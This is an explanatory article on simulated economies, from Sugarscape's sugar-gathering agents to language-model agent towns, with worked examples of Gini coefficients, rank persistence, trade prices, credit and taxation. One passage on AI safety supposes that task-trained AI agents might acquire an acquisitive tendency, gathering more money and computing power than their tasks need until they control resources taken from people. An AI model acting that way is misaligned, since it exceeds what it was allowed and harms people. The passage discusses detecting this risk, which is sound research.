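# Simulated economies from Sugarscape to language-model agent markets: what they show about resource accumulation

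## How a simulated economy works and how its wealth is measured

A simulated economy is a computer program in which many separate units, called agents, gather, trade, use up and sometimes invest resources. Each agent observes its situation and chooses what to do. When the patterns of the whole population arise from the agents' separate actions, the simulation is called an artificial society. The best-known early example is Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in a 1996 book. Its agents followed a few written rules. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models, the systems behind chatbots, to control the agents in many such simulations. These agents earn wages, set prices and haggle.

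In many of these simulated economies, a few agents end up with much of the wealth. The cause of this concentration and its relevance to AI agents that handle real money depend on how the researchers built the simulation and what they measured.

### The parts of the program

*Wealth Distribution*, a model included with the NetLogo simulation software, is a simplified relative of Sugarscape. Its world is a grid of patches that grow grain. People walk towards the most grain they can see and gather it, and each person eats a fixed amount per time step. Anyone who runs out of grain or reaches the end of a set lifespan dies and is replaced by one child, who has a random appetite and a random amount of grain between what the poorest and richest people hold. A person's wealth is the grain they have stored. Wealth is roughly equal at the start, but the population usually ends up with many poor people,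 fewer in the middle and very few rich.

*Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, a 2025 review by Axtell and Farmer, lists the parts that such models often have, and the grain world has them too. The people are the agents. Each agent's endowment is its starting store of grain, appetite, range of sight and lifespan. The patches and their growth make up the environment, and the rule of action is to walk towards the most grain. The program also needs a scheme for whose turn it is and code that records the results. A few people become rich during the run, although no equation in the program sets the distribution of wealth.

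Turn order sounds like housekeeping, but it can change who gets rich. Suppose two agents stand next to the same full patch, and whoever gets there first takes the grain. If the program always works down its list of agents in the same order, the one nearer the top wins every such race, for no reason to do with appetite or eyesight. Axtell and Farmer describe three common schemes:

- Uniform activation gives every agent one move per period, in an order that the program reshuffles regularly.
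- Random activation draws one agent at a time. In a period of 100 draws from 100 agents, about 37 agents never get a turn, while others get two or three.
- Poisson clock activation gives each agent its own random timetable.

When agents gather resources on their turns, random activation alone makes their holdings a little unequal. Axtell and Farmer also warn against moving all the agents at the same instant, which can produce patterns that are only artifacts of the timing. Designers of simulations with language models must also choose when agents act. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated the Lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 language-model agents and let each one wake and act at its own moment within the simulated hour.

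The environment usually keeps the accounts as well. The Pokhara town is a closed economy, meaning no money appears or vanishes unrecorded. The researchers checked the total against the agents' balances at each of 41,328 points in time, which guards against mistaking a bookkeeping error for wealth.

Chance may decide where people start or which of two equally good patches they pick. A computer generates random numbers from a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting number. The same starting conditions and seed normally give exactly the same run, so a single run shows only that these rules can lead to this result. Researchers repeat the run with many seeds to learn what usually happens. They test the effect of one feature with a matched-seed comparison, in which two runs share their random starting conditions and differ only in that feature. Regmi and colleagues drew the seeds for all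 their experiments from one pool to allow such comparisons. The match is looser with language models, because they usually pick words partly at random, and the simulation's seed may not fix those choices.

Published descriptions often leave such details out. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, set out a standard format in which modellers state which entities exist, what variables describe them, which of them act in what order, and how the run begins. They also advise, "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." This is good advice for anyone studying wealth, because a modeller may call agents greedy when the code contains only a rule to walk towards grain.

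### Three kinds of decision-maker

Formally, an agent is a function that takes what the agent can observe of the current state of the world and returns an action. The environment takes every agent's action and returns the next state. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies 737 papers on simulated economies, partly by how they implement the agent function. Most of the papers use written rules, some form of learning, or a language model.

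Written rules are the oldest method of deciding how simulated agents behave. Axtell and Farmer give the example of a firm that lowers its prices by 5% whenever it has too much stock. The researcher can read the rule, change one number and rerun the simulation, which makes causes fairly easy to isolate.

With reinforcement learning, the researcher sets a reward, such as a point for every coin earned, and a learning program adjusts the agent's behaviour through repeated trial and error to collect more of it, producing a trained policy. The researcher does not write the behaviour directly, but an agent that hoards coins may do so simply because it was rewarded for collecting them.

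A language-model agent reads a description of where it is, what it holds and what it may do. The model replies with an action, and the program carries it out if the rules of the world allow. The agent can also carry memories and beliefs from one turn to the next. Its habits come largely from training before the simulation, so the researcher cannot find them in the program's code or trace them to a reward in the simulated world. Axtell and Farmer describe a similar difficulty with older models whose agents had elaborate simulated minds. When a social pattern appears among such agents, it is unclear whether their minds, their interactions or both produced it.

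### Measuring who holds what

Suppose five agents end a run holding 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 units, 20 in all. The simplest measure of this inequality is the top share, the fraction of all wealth that the richest x% of agents hold. The richest fifth here is one agent with 13 of the 20 units, so the top-fifth share is 65%.

The Lorenz curve takes everyone into account. Line the agents up from poorest to richest and keep a running total. The poorest fifth hold 5% of the wealth, the poorest two fifths 10%, then come 20%, 35% and finally 100%. Plotted against the share of the population, these points form a curve that sags below the straight diagonal that equal holdings would give. The Gini coefficient is the size of the sag: the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. That whole area is always 0.5. The area under the curve is 0.24 in this example, so

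Gini = (0.5 − 0.24) / 0.5 = 0.52.

A Gini of 0 means that all hold the same, and the value approaches 1 when one agent holds everything. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains a second route to the coefficient, through the average gap between two randomly chosen members of the population, divided by twice the average holding. Across the ten possible pairs of agents the gaps add up to 52. Counting each pair in both directions, and each agent paired with itself at a gap of zero, gives 25 pairings with gaps of 104 in total, and

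Gini = (104 / 25) / (2 × 4) = 0.52.

Leaving out the self-pairings would give 0.65. The choice matters a lot with five agents and very little with thousands, and a small sample may need a correction, according to the notes to NetLogo's model. When a study's population is small, the version it used is worth checking.

Quite different distributions can have the same Gini. Five agents holding 0, 1, 2, 7 and 10 units also have a Gini of 0.52, yet the richest has only half the wealth. Our World in Data notes that the Gini is more sensitive to changes around the middle of a distribution than at its extremes, and that in the United States the income share of the richest 1% has risen much more, proportionally, than the Gini has. The top share is more useful than the Gini for detecting a single agent pulling away from the rest.

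### The same Gini, two histories

Both measures describe one moment. Call the five agents A to E and follow them over six periods. In one possible history, A holds 13 units in every period and nobody else's holdings change either. In another, each holding passes to the next agent along at every step:

| Period | A | B | C | D | E | Gini | Rank correlation with period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
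| 1 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 0.52 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 0.52 | −0.63 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

The Gini stays the same from period to period in both histories. But computing it on each agent's average wealth over the first five periods gives 0 for the rotation, where every agent averages 4 units, and still gives 0.52 for the history where A stays rich.

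The economist Milton Friedman drew this contrast for family incomes in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He imagined two societies with the same distribution of annual income, one in which families constantly change places and one in which each keeps its place year after year. He thought the rigid society was clearly the more unequal. He also argued that capitalism favours the mobile kind, but the thought experiment does not depend on that claim. An agent's average over time is also no help if the agent dies in a bad period. If agents in the rotating world needed two units per period to live, two of the five would die in the first period.

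Rank persistence, the correlation between agents' wealth ranks at the start and end of a run, can distinguish the histories. A value of 1 means that no agent changed rank, 0 means that the starting ranks do not predict the final ones, and a negative value means that the rich and the poor tended to swap places. When A stays rich, rank persistence is 1. In the rotating world, it depends on when the run stops. A run that stops at period 6 also scores 1, even though every agent has been the richest at some point. Two snapshots cannot show what happened between them, so it helps to compare several.

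Regmi and colleagues measured their town over several lengths of simulated time. After two weeks, rank persistence was 0.964, and only 21% of agents had ever moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking. A random reshuffle would have moved 80%, since each agent would have had a one-in-five chance of landing back in its original fifth. Rank persistence fell to 0.832 over 12 weeks and 0.752 over 26 weeks. The Gini went only from 0.674 to 0.643 in the longest run, so it would not have revealed most of this movement on its own. The 26-week figures come from a single run, and the 12-week figures from four.

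### Having more, gaining more, controlling others

A Gini coefficient or a top share is enough to show that holdings are unequal. The claims that inequality leads to more inequality and that the rich are in control each need separate evidence.

To claim that inequality reinforces itself is to claim that wealth compounds, meaning that the resources people already hold increase how much they gain next. The grain world becomes unequal without compounding. A full store of grain keeps a person from starving, but it does not help them see further or gather faster. A rising Gini coefficient therefore does not prove that wealth is compounding.

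Compounding makes small differences in growth much more important. If two agents start with 100 units each and gain 5 and 6 units a round, they hold 2,600 and 3,100 after 500 rounds, a lead of 19%. If they instead gain 5% and 6% of their holdings each round, the faster one has about 2.6 times as much as the slower after 100 rounds and about 114 times as much after 500. If everyone's wealth grew by the same percentage, though, the Gini coefficient would never change. Compounding widens relative inequality when growth rates differ, which might result from skill, luck, or larger fortunes earning better returns.

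A direct way to test whether wealth compounds is to give extra money to randomly chosen agents and see whether their lead grows. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees to 20 of their 100 agents. Nearly two weeks later, the recipients' lead had shrunk slightly, to 96.7% of the grant, so the extra money had not compounded, at least over that period.

One agent controls others when they cannot get something they need without its consent, or when it can change the rules they live under. This control lasts if they have no way out. Wealth can lead to control only if the program contains actions that allow it. The richest person in the grain world cannot hire, lend, fence off a patch or charge for passage, so no one would have power there even if the Gini were close to 1. In the Pokhara town, some agents own businesses and may set prices and pay wages, which could give them control over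 the agents who work and eat there. Han and colleagues found very few simulated economies in which the agents' behaviour can change the rules of the economy. The number of rich agents also matters. Friedman believed that private fortunes can protect freedom because they create independent centres of power that offset the state's, but this argument fails if there is only one fortune.

AI safety researchers have reason to care about how agents accumulate resources. Money and computing power are useful for almost any task, so a system trained to complete tasks might pick up a slight acquisitive tendency, a disposition to gather or keep more resources than the task needs. This could be harmless in one agent, but across many agents and long periods, slight tendencies might add up, perhaps helped by compounding, until AI systems control resources that nobody meant to hand over. Han and colleagues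 propose simulated economies as a testbed for dangers that arise between agents, such as collusion and cascading failure.

Acquisitive tendencies are hard to detect in such a testbed. The Gini coefficient among the agents measures gaps relative to the average, so it does not change if every agent ends up with 10% more than it would otherwise have had. The extra 10% has to come from somewhere, and outside the simulation it might well come from people. To see that loss, a researcher would have to include those people in the simulated economy and count their holdings too.

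## Sugarscape: how simple rules produce unequal wealth

All agents in Sugarscape gather sugar by the same rule, yet some end up with many times more than others. Epstein and Axtell built the model at the Brookings Institution in Washington and published it in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). Their first agents only collected sugar. They then added children, combat, trade, credit and disease, each of which a user can switch on or off. The inequality appears before any of these additions and requires only a landscape, a rule for moving, and death.

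### The landscape and its rules

The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges join up, so an agent that walks off the eastern edge reappears on the western edge. Each cell has a sugar capacity between 0 and 4 units. Two peaks with a capacity of 4 stand in opposite quarters of the grid, with a valley between them and an area without sugar around them. Every cell starts full and can hold only one agent at a time.

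Sugar grows back at one unit per step until the cell is full. In the notation of American University's *Sugarscape*, a cell with s units and capacity c holds min(s + α, c) units after regrowth, where α is 1 in the standard model. A peak cell takes four steps to refill after an agent empties it.

An agent has two fixed traits. Its vision, from 1 to 6, is the number of cells it can see to the north, south, east and west; it cannot see diagonally. Its metabolism, from 1 to 4, is the amount of sugar it burns per step. Whatever it gathers beyond that goes into its store, and the store is its wealth. In each step the agents act one at a time, in random order:

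1. The agent looks at its own cell and at every unoccupied cell within its vision.
2. It picks the cell with the most sugar. If several tie, it takes the nearest, and if they are equally near, it picks at random.
3. It moves there and collects all the sugar.
4. It subtracts its metabolism from its store. If nothing is left, it dies.

In the first experiments agents could starve but not die of old age, and nobody replaced the dead. Drużdżel, in *Artificial Societies*, reports that a starting population of 400 fell to about 224, roughly the landscape's carrying capacity, or the number of agents it could feed. After 500 steps the survivors were better equipped than the starting population, with mean vision up from 3.5 to 4.1 and mean metabolism down from 2.5 to 1.8. Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape* describes how agents with short sight get stuck on the lower slopes, where every cell they can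 see looks the same, and wander until they happen to come within sight of richer ground.

The speed of regrowth also affects how many agents find the sugar peaks. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's *Complex Systems-Sugarscape* describes a version of the model that Iain Weaver programmed. When cells refill immediately, agents settle on the borders between richer and poorer ground because they see no better cell to move to, and some of those on the poor ground starve. When cells refill slowly, agents have to keep moving, and many more of them find the peaks.

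Later programmers have had to fill some gaps in the rules. Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, found no general agreement on what the rules mean and rewrote them in a formal mathematical language. In some versions, for example, an agent with exactly zero sugar dies, while in Runestone Academy's it survives until its store is negative. Results from later versions are good evidence about the general pattern, but their numbers may not closely match the book's.

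### The wealth run

An agent that survives the early famine in this first version can live forever and pile up sugar without limit, so the distribution of wealth never settles. For their study of wealth, Epstein and Axtell gave each agent a maximum age. They also added a replacement rule: when an agent dies, from hunger or old age, a newcomer with fresh random traits appears on a random empty cell. The dead agent's sugar disappears. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape*, list the settings:

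| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | 250 |
| Starting sugar | 5 to 25 units |
| Metabolism | 1 to 4 units per step |
| Vision | 1 to 6 cells |
| Maximum age | 60 to 100 steps |
| Regrowth | 1 unit per step |

The program draws each agent's traits at random, with every whole number in the range equally likely.

Quinqueton (2004) reports in *Sugarscape* that the Gini coefficient rose from 0.230 to 0.503 during the run described in the book, as the distribution went from nearly symmetrical to heavily skewed. The starting figure comes from the agents' initial endowments, which are whole numbers drawn uniformly from 5 to 25 and have an expected Gini of 0.233. The increase to 0.503 came from agents gathering, eating and dying.

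Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality* repeats the run for 500 steps. The distribution hardly changes after about 200 steps. By then a quarter of the agents hold about 10 units or less, half hold about 20 or less, and a quarter hold about 40 or more. The richest has over 150. So the typical agent has no more than it might have received at birth. In *Sugarscape 3 Wealth Distribution*, Wilensky notes that most agents in NetLogo's version of this run also stay near their starting endowment, and only a minority have above-average wealth.

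Wealth stays unequally distributed even as the rich agents die and are replaced. Everyone present at the start is dead after about 100 steps, and a rich agent's replacement starts with a random endowment in a random place. Izquierdo and colleagues proved that the long-run distribution does not depend on the starting conditions. Their proof relies on an extremely unlikely disaster. The desert has 305 cells from which an agent with a vision of 1 can see no sugar, enough to hold all 250 agents. There is always a tiny chance that, for a while, every new agent will have a vision of 1 and land in one of these cells. The landscape then refills, the agents can all starve in the same step, and the next population is drawn at random, just as the first was. Since any state of the world can lead to this restart, and the restart can lead to any other state, any advantage from the starting conditions eventually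 disappears.

### Why some agents get rich

Suppose two agents each start with 15 units and harvest 3 per step, but one has a metabolism of 1 and the other a metabolism of 3. The first saves 2 units per step and the second saves nothing, so after 50 steps they hold 115 and 15 units. A third agent with the same start and harvest but a metabolism of 4 would lose 1 unit per step and starve at step 15.

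In each step, an agent gains its harvest minus its metabolism, regardless of how much wealth it already has. The agent with 115 units gained 100 in its first 50 steps and, if nothing else changes, will gain another 100 in the next 50. As in the grain world, wealth does not compound because stored wealth earns no return.

Differences in greed do not explain the skew either, because all agents follow the same movement rule, whether they end up with 10 units or 150. *Replacing Sugarscape* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2023) describes the agents as inherently greedy, and the rule fits that description, since an agent with 200 units in store still walks to the richest cell it can see.

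Agents do differ in ability, place, luck and age. Low metabolism directly increases savings, and long vision increases the harvest. Place can matter more than either. A newcomer with a vision of 1, a metabolism of 2 and 10 units of sugar dies in five steps in the middle of the desert because it has nowhere better to go, but the same newcomer might prosper near a peak. An agent on a rich cell also keeps others off it. Luck determines each agent's traits and birthplace, and later who moves first and who wins a tie.

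Differences in age, which are easy to overlook, also produce inequality. Suppose five agents have identical traits and luck, and each starts with 15 units and saves 2 per step. At ages 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, they hold 15, 55, 95, 135 and 175 units. The Gini among them is 0.34, even though their lives will have been identical if they all die at the same age. Age differences account for part of the inequality in any snapshot of Sugarscape. How large a part cannot be determined from the figure of 0.503, because all four causes operate at once in the book's run. Separating them would take further runs, such as one in which every agent has the same metabolism.

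### Spice and the price of a trade

Agents in the basic model interact only by blocking one another's moves. To give them a reason to trade, Epstein and Axtell added a second good, spice, which has its own peaks. Each agent now has a separate metabolism for each good and dies if it runs out of either.

An agent therefore needs some way to judge which good it needs more. Let w₁ and w₂ be its stores of sugar and spice, and m₁ and m₂ its metabolisms for them. Its welfare is

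W = w₁^(m₁/M) × w₂^(m₂/M), where M = m₁ + m₂.

Because the formula multiplies the two stores, an agent with no spice has zero welfare, however much sugar it holds. The good that the agent burns faster has the larger exponent. When agents move, they now choose the cell that would give them the highest welfare.

The terms of trade depend on the marginal rate of substitution (MRS), the amount of spice an agent would give up for a little more sugar without becoming worse off, per unit of sugar. With this welfare function,

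MRS = (w₂/m₂) / (w₁/m₁).

The top of the fraction is how many steps the agent's spice would last, and the bottom is how many steps its sugar would last. An MRS below 1 means spice will run out first, and an MRS above 1 means sugar will.

When two neighbours have different marginal rates of substitution (MRS), the one with the higher MRS gives spice and receives sugar. The price, in units of spice per unit of sugar, is the geometric mean of their two rates (the square root of their product). If the price is 1 or more, they trade one unit of sugar for that amount of spice. If it is below 1, they trade one unit of spice for 1/price units of sugar. They make a trade only if it leaves both better off and does not reverse which of them has the higher MRS, and they keep trading until no such trade remains.

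Take agent A with 20 sugar and 5 spice, and agent B with 5 sugar and 20 spice, and let all their metabolisms be equal. A's rate is 5/20 = 0.25, B's is 20/5 = 4, and the price is √(0.25 × 4) = 1. They swap one unit of sugar for one of spice, and then do it again:

| | A's sugar and spice | B's sugar and spice | A's MRS | B's MRS | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | 20 and 5 | 5 and 20 | 0.25 | 4 | 10 |
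| After 1 swap | 19 and 6 | 6 and 19 | 0.32 | 3.17 | 10.7 |
| After 7 swaps | 13 and 12 | 12 and 13 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 12.5 |

An eighth swap would leave A with 12 sugar and 13 spice, which is no better for A than 13 and 12, and the two rates would have crossed, so trading stops. Each agent still owns 25 units, so a Gini computed on total units would be 0 both before and after trading, although both agents are now much safer. If each metabolism is 1, A's spice would have lasted 5 steps without a harvest before trading and will now last 12.

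### What trade did to survival and inequality

Epstein and Axtell reported that trade and lending raised the carrying capacity by 10% to 25%. In the version that the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science describes, about 115 agents survive without trade and 130 with it, a gain of 13%. Kremer-Herman and Gupta, who rebuilt the features of every chapter of the book, found a much smaller gain from trade and lending. It averaged about 3% and reached 5% at most, and with a few seeds the carrying capacity fell slightly. They suspect that the book omits some settings that matter. They also let agents trade fractions of a unit, where the original model used whole numbers. A modest benefit looks likely, but its size evidently depends on details that nobody has identified.

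Trade had a larger effect on populations near extinction. Tyson (1997), in *Artificial Societies*, describes agents with poor vision and high metabolism that died out in run after run until Epstein and Axtell let them trade. Many still died, but agents with only sugar could now trade with agents that had only spice. A few prospered and had children, and the population recovered and went through repeated booms and declines. In a similarly harsh setting, the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science reports that without trade, the population crashed after one generation in about four runs out of five and was usually extinct soon after. With trade, it came close to extinction but recovered in about four runs out of five.

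Trade also made the society more unequal, according to Drużdżel, who singles out horizontal inequality, meaning unequal results for people who started out alike. This can happen because prices are local, so two identical agents can do better or worse depending on who is next to them. Suppose that instead of B, agent A, with its 20 sugar and 5 spice, had met a neighbour with 10 of each. The neighbour's rate is 1, so the price is √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5, and A pays two units of sugar for one of spice. A ends the first trade with 18 sugar and 6 spice, while a twin who met B would have 19 and 6, although both trades are voluntary and both help A.

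Prices tend towards a common level when agents only gather and trade, although some useful trades never happen, as the economist Leigh Tesfatsion notes in a review of *Growing Artificial Societies*. Once agents also have children and influence one another's culture, prices stay more volatile and drift. Epstein told Tyson that such results challenge "the efficiency of unregulated markets at a very deep level". They do challenge theories that assume immortal traders with fixed tastes. But Sugarscape's traders can deal only with their immediate neighbours, and there are no shops, brokers or posted prices, so the model provides little evidence about markets where people can compare offers.

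### Inheritance and credit

In the basic wealth run, an agent's sugar disappears when it dies. Under the inheritance rule, the agent's children share its sugar equally, so agents must be able to reproduce. Two neighbours can have a child if they are of opposite sexes and fertile age, each has at least as much sugar as it was born with, and there is an empty cell beside them. Each parent gives the child half of its own birth endowment, and the child's vision and metabolism come from its parents.

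The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science found more rich agents with inheritance than without it. Inheritance also slowed natural selection for long sight and low metabolism, because a child with poor traits could live on its parents' savings and pass those traits on. In Epstein and Axtell's runs, average vision fell over time. Epstein told Tyson that if you are born rich, "you don't feel the selection pressure as much." Inherited sugar still earns no return, but it lets an advantage in wealth continue after the agent that built it up dies. It also helps an heir have children sooner, since only agents with enough sugar can reproduce.

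Agents can earn a return on sugar by lending it. In the Centre's version, an agent that is fertile but too poor to have a child can borrow from a neighbour. Agents past fertile age can lend up to half their wealth, and fertile agents can lend whatever they don't need to have a child themselves. The borrower repays the loan with interest after ten steps. At a rate of 10%, a loan of 20 units brings back 22, while 20 units kept in storage stay at 20. A borrower who cannot repay in full hands over half of its wealth, and the rest of the debt becomes a new loan with further interest, so the amount owed to the lender can compound.

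A hierarchy forms, with agents that only lend at the top, agents that both lend and borrow in the middle, and agents that only borrow at the bottom. The proportions stay fairly steady even when slower sugar regrowth shrinks the population. With inheritance, fewer agents are in the top two groups, and most neither lend nor borrow because more of them have enough sugar of their own. Lending is also part of the disputed 10% to 25% gain in carrying capacity.

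These rules also limit how far credit can concentrate wealth. Agents borrow only to have children and only from neighbours. A debt is cancelled if either side dies, unless the inheritance rule passes a dead lender's claim to its children. The interest rate is set in the program, so a rich lender cannot raise it. The hierarchy shows who owes sugar to whom, but lenders cannot attach conditions to loans or otherwise control what borrowers do.

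### What Epstein and Axtell claimed

Sugarscape was designed to find out which local rules are sufficient to produce a familiar social pattern. Economists had often explained such patterns with perfectly informed agents or with a single "representative" agent standing for everyone. Sugarscape's agents know only what they can see from where they stand, yet a skewed distribution of wealth appears. *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 1999) lists this distribution among the patterns that researchers had grown from local rules, along with firm sizes and prices in decentralised markets. Tesfatsion found the patterns themselves less surprising than the fact that such simple local rules were often enough to produce them. She suggested that the decisive test of an explanation might one day be "can you grow it?"

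Sugarscape's rules can produce unequal wealth, but so can other rules, such as those that let wealth compound or let agents rob each other. How much a successful simulation explains is disputed, but Sugarscape does show that unequal wealth by itself does not prove the presence of compounding, trade, inheritance or differences in greed.

### Is the inequality inevitable?

People who describe Sugarscape often present its inequality as inevitable. Quang, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Agent-Based Models in Social Physics*, write that the inequality is a characteristic of the model itself, does not depend on its details, and persists when the agents' metabolism or the starting distribution of sugar changes. Epstein similarly told Tyson that skewed wealth persisted in run after run under many variations of the rules and environment. The lecture notes from American University support part of this.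 They describe a model that starts every agent with 15 units instead of a random amount, and report that such choices have little effect on the outcome.

All this is good evidence that the skew is robust to changes in what agents start with and how much they eat. But in all these variations an agent can store as much sugar as it likes, keeps all of it while it lives, and owes nothing to anyone. *Case study*, by Kearney, Mattison and Thompson, adds a government that takes the same percentage of every agent's sugar every ten steps and divides the proceeds equally. Agents still differed in their traits and walked to the richest cell in sight, but higher taxes generally lowered the Gini. At a relatively high tax rate it fell to 0.02, close to perfect equality.

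Taxation in this model made wealth more equal but reduced its mean, from 358 units with no tax to 157 with a tax of 20%. The poorest quarter did best at a rate of about 4%. At lower rates there was more sugar in total but the poor got little of it, and at higher rates their larger share did not make up for the smaller total.

Most of this trade-off, though, rests on an extra rule that the researchers added to represent investment. When an agent moves on, it leaves behind some sugar for the landscape, in the amount

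(1/5) × (its wealth / average wealth)^1.1.

The exponent is greater than 1, so concentrated wealth always yields more than the same wealth spread evenly. Ten equally rich agents leave 2 units between them when they move, but if one of the ten owns everything, it leaves about 2.5. The researchers chose this rule to represent the argument that the rich create more wealth, and they say their result depends on this choice. The low Gini is easier to trust than the fall in mean wealth, because taking from everyone in proportion and giving back equally narrows relative gaps in almost any model.

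Runestone Academy says it would be too much to claim that Sugarscape explains real inequality, but that the variations suggest inequality is characteristic of many economies, even very simple ones, and that taxes and transfers do not easily remove it. The point about taxes and transfers is hard to reconcile with a Gini of 0.02, unless "easily" means without cost, and the size of that cost was assumed. The experiments support only the claim that wealth in a world like Sugarscape will become skewed if agents differ in ability, place, luck and age, can save without limit, and never have to share.

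### Does the distribution follow Pareto's law?

Sugarscape's results are also often said to match Pareto's law, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied the distribution of income and wealth in the nineteenth century. In its exact form, the law is that the fraction of people with wealth above w is proportional to w^(−α), for some positive constant α. Every time w doubles, the fraction shrinks by the same factor, however high w already is, so the distribution has a long tail of very large fortunes.

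Some writers use the name "Pareto's law" much more loosely. The description of NetLogo's grain world mentions the law only because wealth there ends up skewed. When Epstein said that the law had held up, he also meant a qualitative similarity to real societies. Sugarscape has that similarity, but its wealth distribution does not follow the exact law.

Sugarscape's rules prevent wealth from following Pareto's law, which sets no upper limit on wealth. An agent can harvest at most 4 units per step and must consume at least 1, so it can save at most 3. An agent that starts with 25 units and lives for 100 steps can therefore reach about 325, and only if it harvests a full peak cell at every step.

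Runestone Academy's figures roughly illustrate the difference. About half of the agents hold more than 20 units and about a quarter hold more than 40, so doubling the threshold halves the number. If that pattern continued, about 16 of the 250 agents would hold more than 160 units and about 8 would hold more than 320, which is almost the theoretical limit. The actual run has no such group of very rich agents, and its richest holds somewhere above 150 units. Extending the pattern from the middle of the population is crude, because economists usually apply Pareto's law only to the richest part, but the limit would cut off the tail wherever it began.

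Runestone Academy finds that Sugarscape's wealth distribution looks closer to a lognormal one, in which the logarithms of the agents' holdings form a bell curve, but with the right-hand tail cut short. Quang and colleagues also accept that it does not perfectly follow Pareto's law, which they illustrate with the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth. A Pareto distribution with that property has a Gini of about 0.76, well above Sugarscape's 0.503. One standard way to get a Pareto tail is to let wealth grow in proportion to its current size, at rates that vary by chance, but the basic Sugarscape has no such growth.

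## Later economies of rule-following and trained agents

Ability, place, luck and age all contribute to inequality in Sugarscape at once. Later researchers built economies that omit some of these factors, or change one and keep the rest. Their results help separate the effects of ability, luck, returns on wealth and the rules of the economy.

### Sugarscape with shorter lives and a limit on taking

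In *Simulation of Emergence in Artificial Societies* (2021), Foguelman, Ferreyra and colleagues rebuilt Sugarscape with 50 agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Their agents live for 5 to 25 units of time, compared with 60 to 100 steps in the book, and burn 1 or 2 units of sugar at a time instead of 1 to 4. The Gini coefficient rose from about 0.22 to 0.42, while in the book's run it reached 0.503.

Shorter lives should reduce inequality because they leave less time to save. In the earlier example of five agents that differ only in age, the Gini was 0.34 when ages ranged from 0 to 80, and it is 0.23 when they are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. A narrower range of metabolism should also lower it, since agents then save at more similar rates. But the researchers also changed the size of the grid, the number of agents and the timing of moves, so it is unclear from the comparison with the book how much of the drop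 came from shorter lives.

In a second experiment, Foguelman and colleagues changed one rule so that each agent checked the population's Gini coefficient before collecting sugar. If the coefficient was above a set threshold, the agent took only as much sugar as its metabolism needed. With thresholds of 0.4 or below, the coefficient settled near the threshold, except that a threshold of 0.2 gave 0.27.

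That exception probably arises because agents that take only what they need save nothing, so as older agents die, the distribution of sugar drifts back towards the distribution at birth. Birth endowments alone give a Gini of about 0.23, and a limit on taking cannot easily push inequality below that.

Sugarscape's agents are all equally greedy, but inequality still falls if they all stop taking more than they need. This requires the agents to know the Gini coefficient of their whole society, though, which is far more than Sugarscape's agents can normally see.

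### Traders that bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much an economy's outcome depends on its agents' intelligence by removing almost all of it.

Their market was a continuous double auction. Buyers can post bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid equals or exceeds an asking price. The trade price is whichever of the two was posted first. Each buyer has a private value for the good and each seller has a private cost. If a buyer with a value of 10 buys from a seller with a cost of 2, the trade creates a surplus of 8, which the price divides between them. Allocative efficiency is the surplus the traders create as a fraction of the most they could have created.

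Suppose three buyers have values of 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 9. The maximum surplus is 11, which is reached when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. If the buyer with a value of 4 trades with the cheapest seller first, that trade creates a surplus of only 2. The buyer with a value of 10 can still trade with the seller whose cost is 5, but the remaining buyer and seller have no profitable trade. The total surplus is then 7, so the efficiency is 64% of the maximum.

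*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) traces the experiment to a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Students traded by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them, and asked their teachers for a program to compete against. Gode and Sunder wrote one in a single line of code. A seller asks a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random amount between zero and its value. These "zero-intelligence" traders have no memory, do not learn and do not try to get a good price, but they never offer to trade at a loss. A market with 12 of them reached about 99% efficiency, virtually the same as the students, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

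Their published experiments covered five markets with different values and costs. They also included random traders that could make a loss. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiencies, in per cent:

| Market | Random traders, losses allowed | Random traders, no losses | Human traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
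| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

Random bids work so well because the auction gives priority to the best price. Suppose one buyer values the good at 10 and bids at random between 0 and 10, while another values it at 4 and bids at random between 0 and 4. In a single round, the second buyer outbids the first only 20% of the time. If the second buyer's value were 9, that buyer would win 45% of the time, but each win would waste only 1 unit of surplus instead of 6. Matches that waste a lot of surplus are therefore rare, even though no trader is trying to avoid them.

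Gode and Sunder later calculated how much some of the rules contribute to efficiency in a simple theoretical market, assuming the mix of traders that lowers efficiency most. With random allocation and no prices, efficiency can approach zero. If bids are binding and the highest bid wins, expected efficiency is at least 75%. Letting sellers name prices too raises this minimum to 81% if the traders can keep bidding, but the minimum is only 50% if the auction ends after one round.

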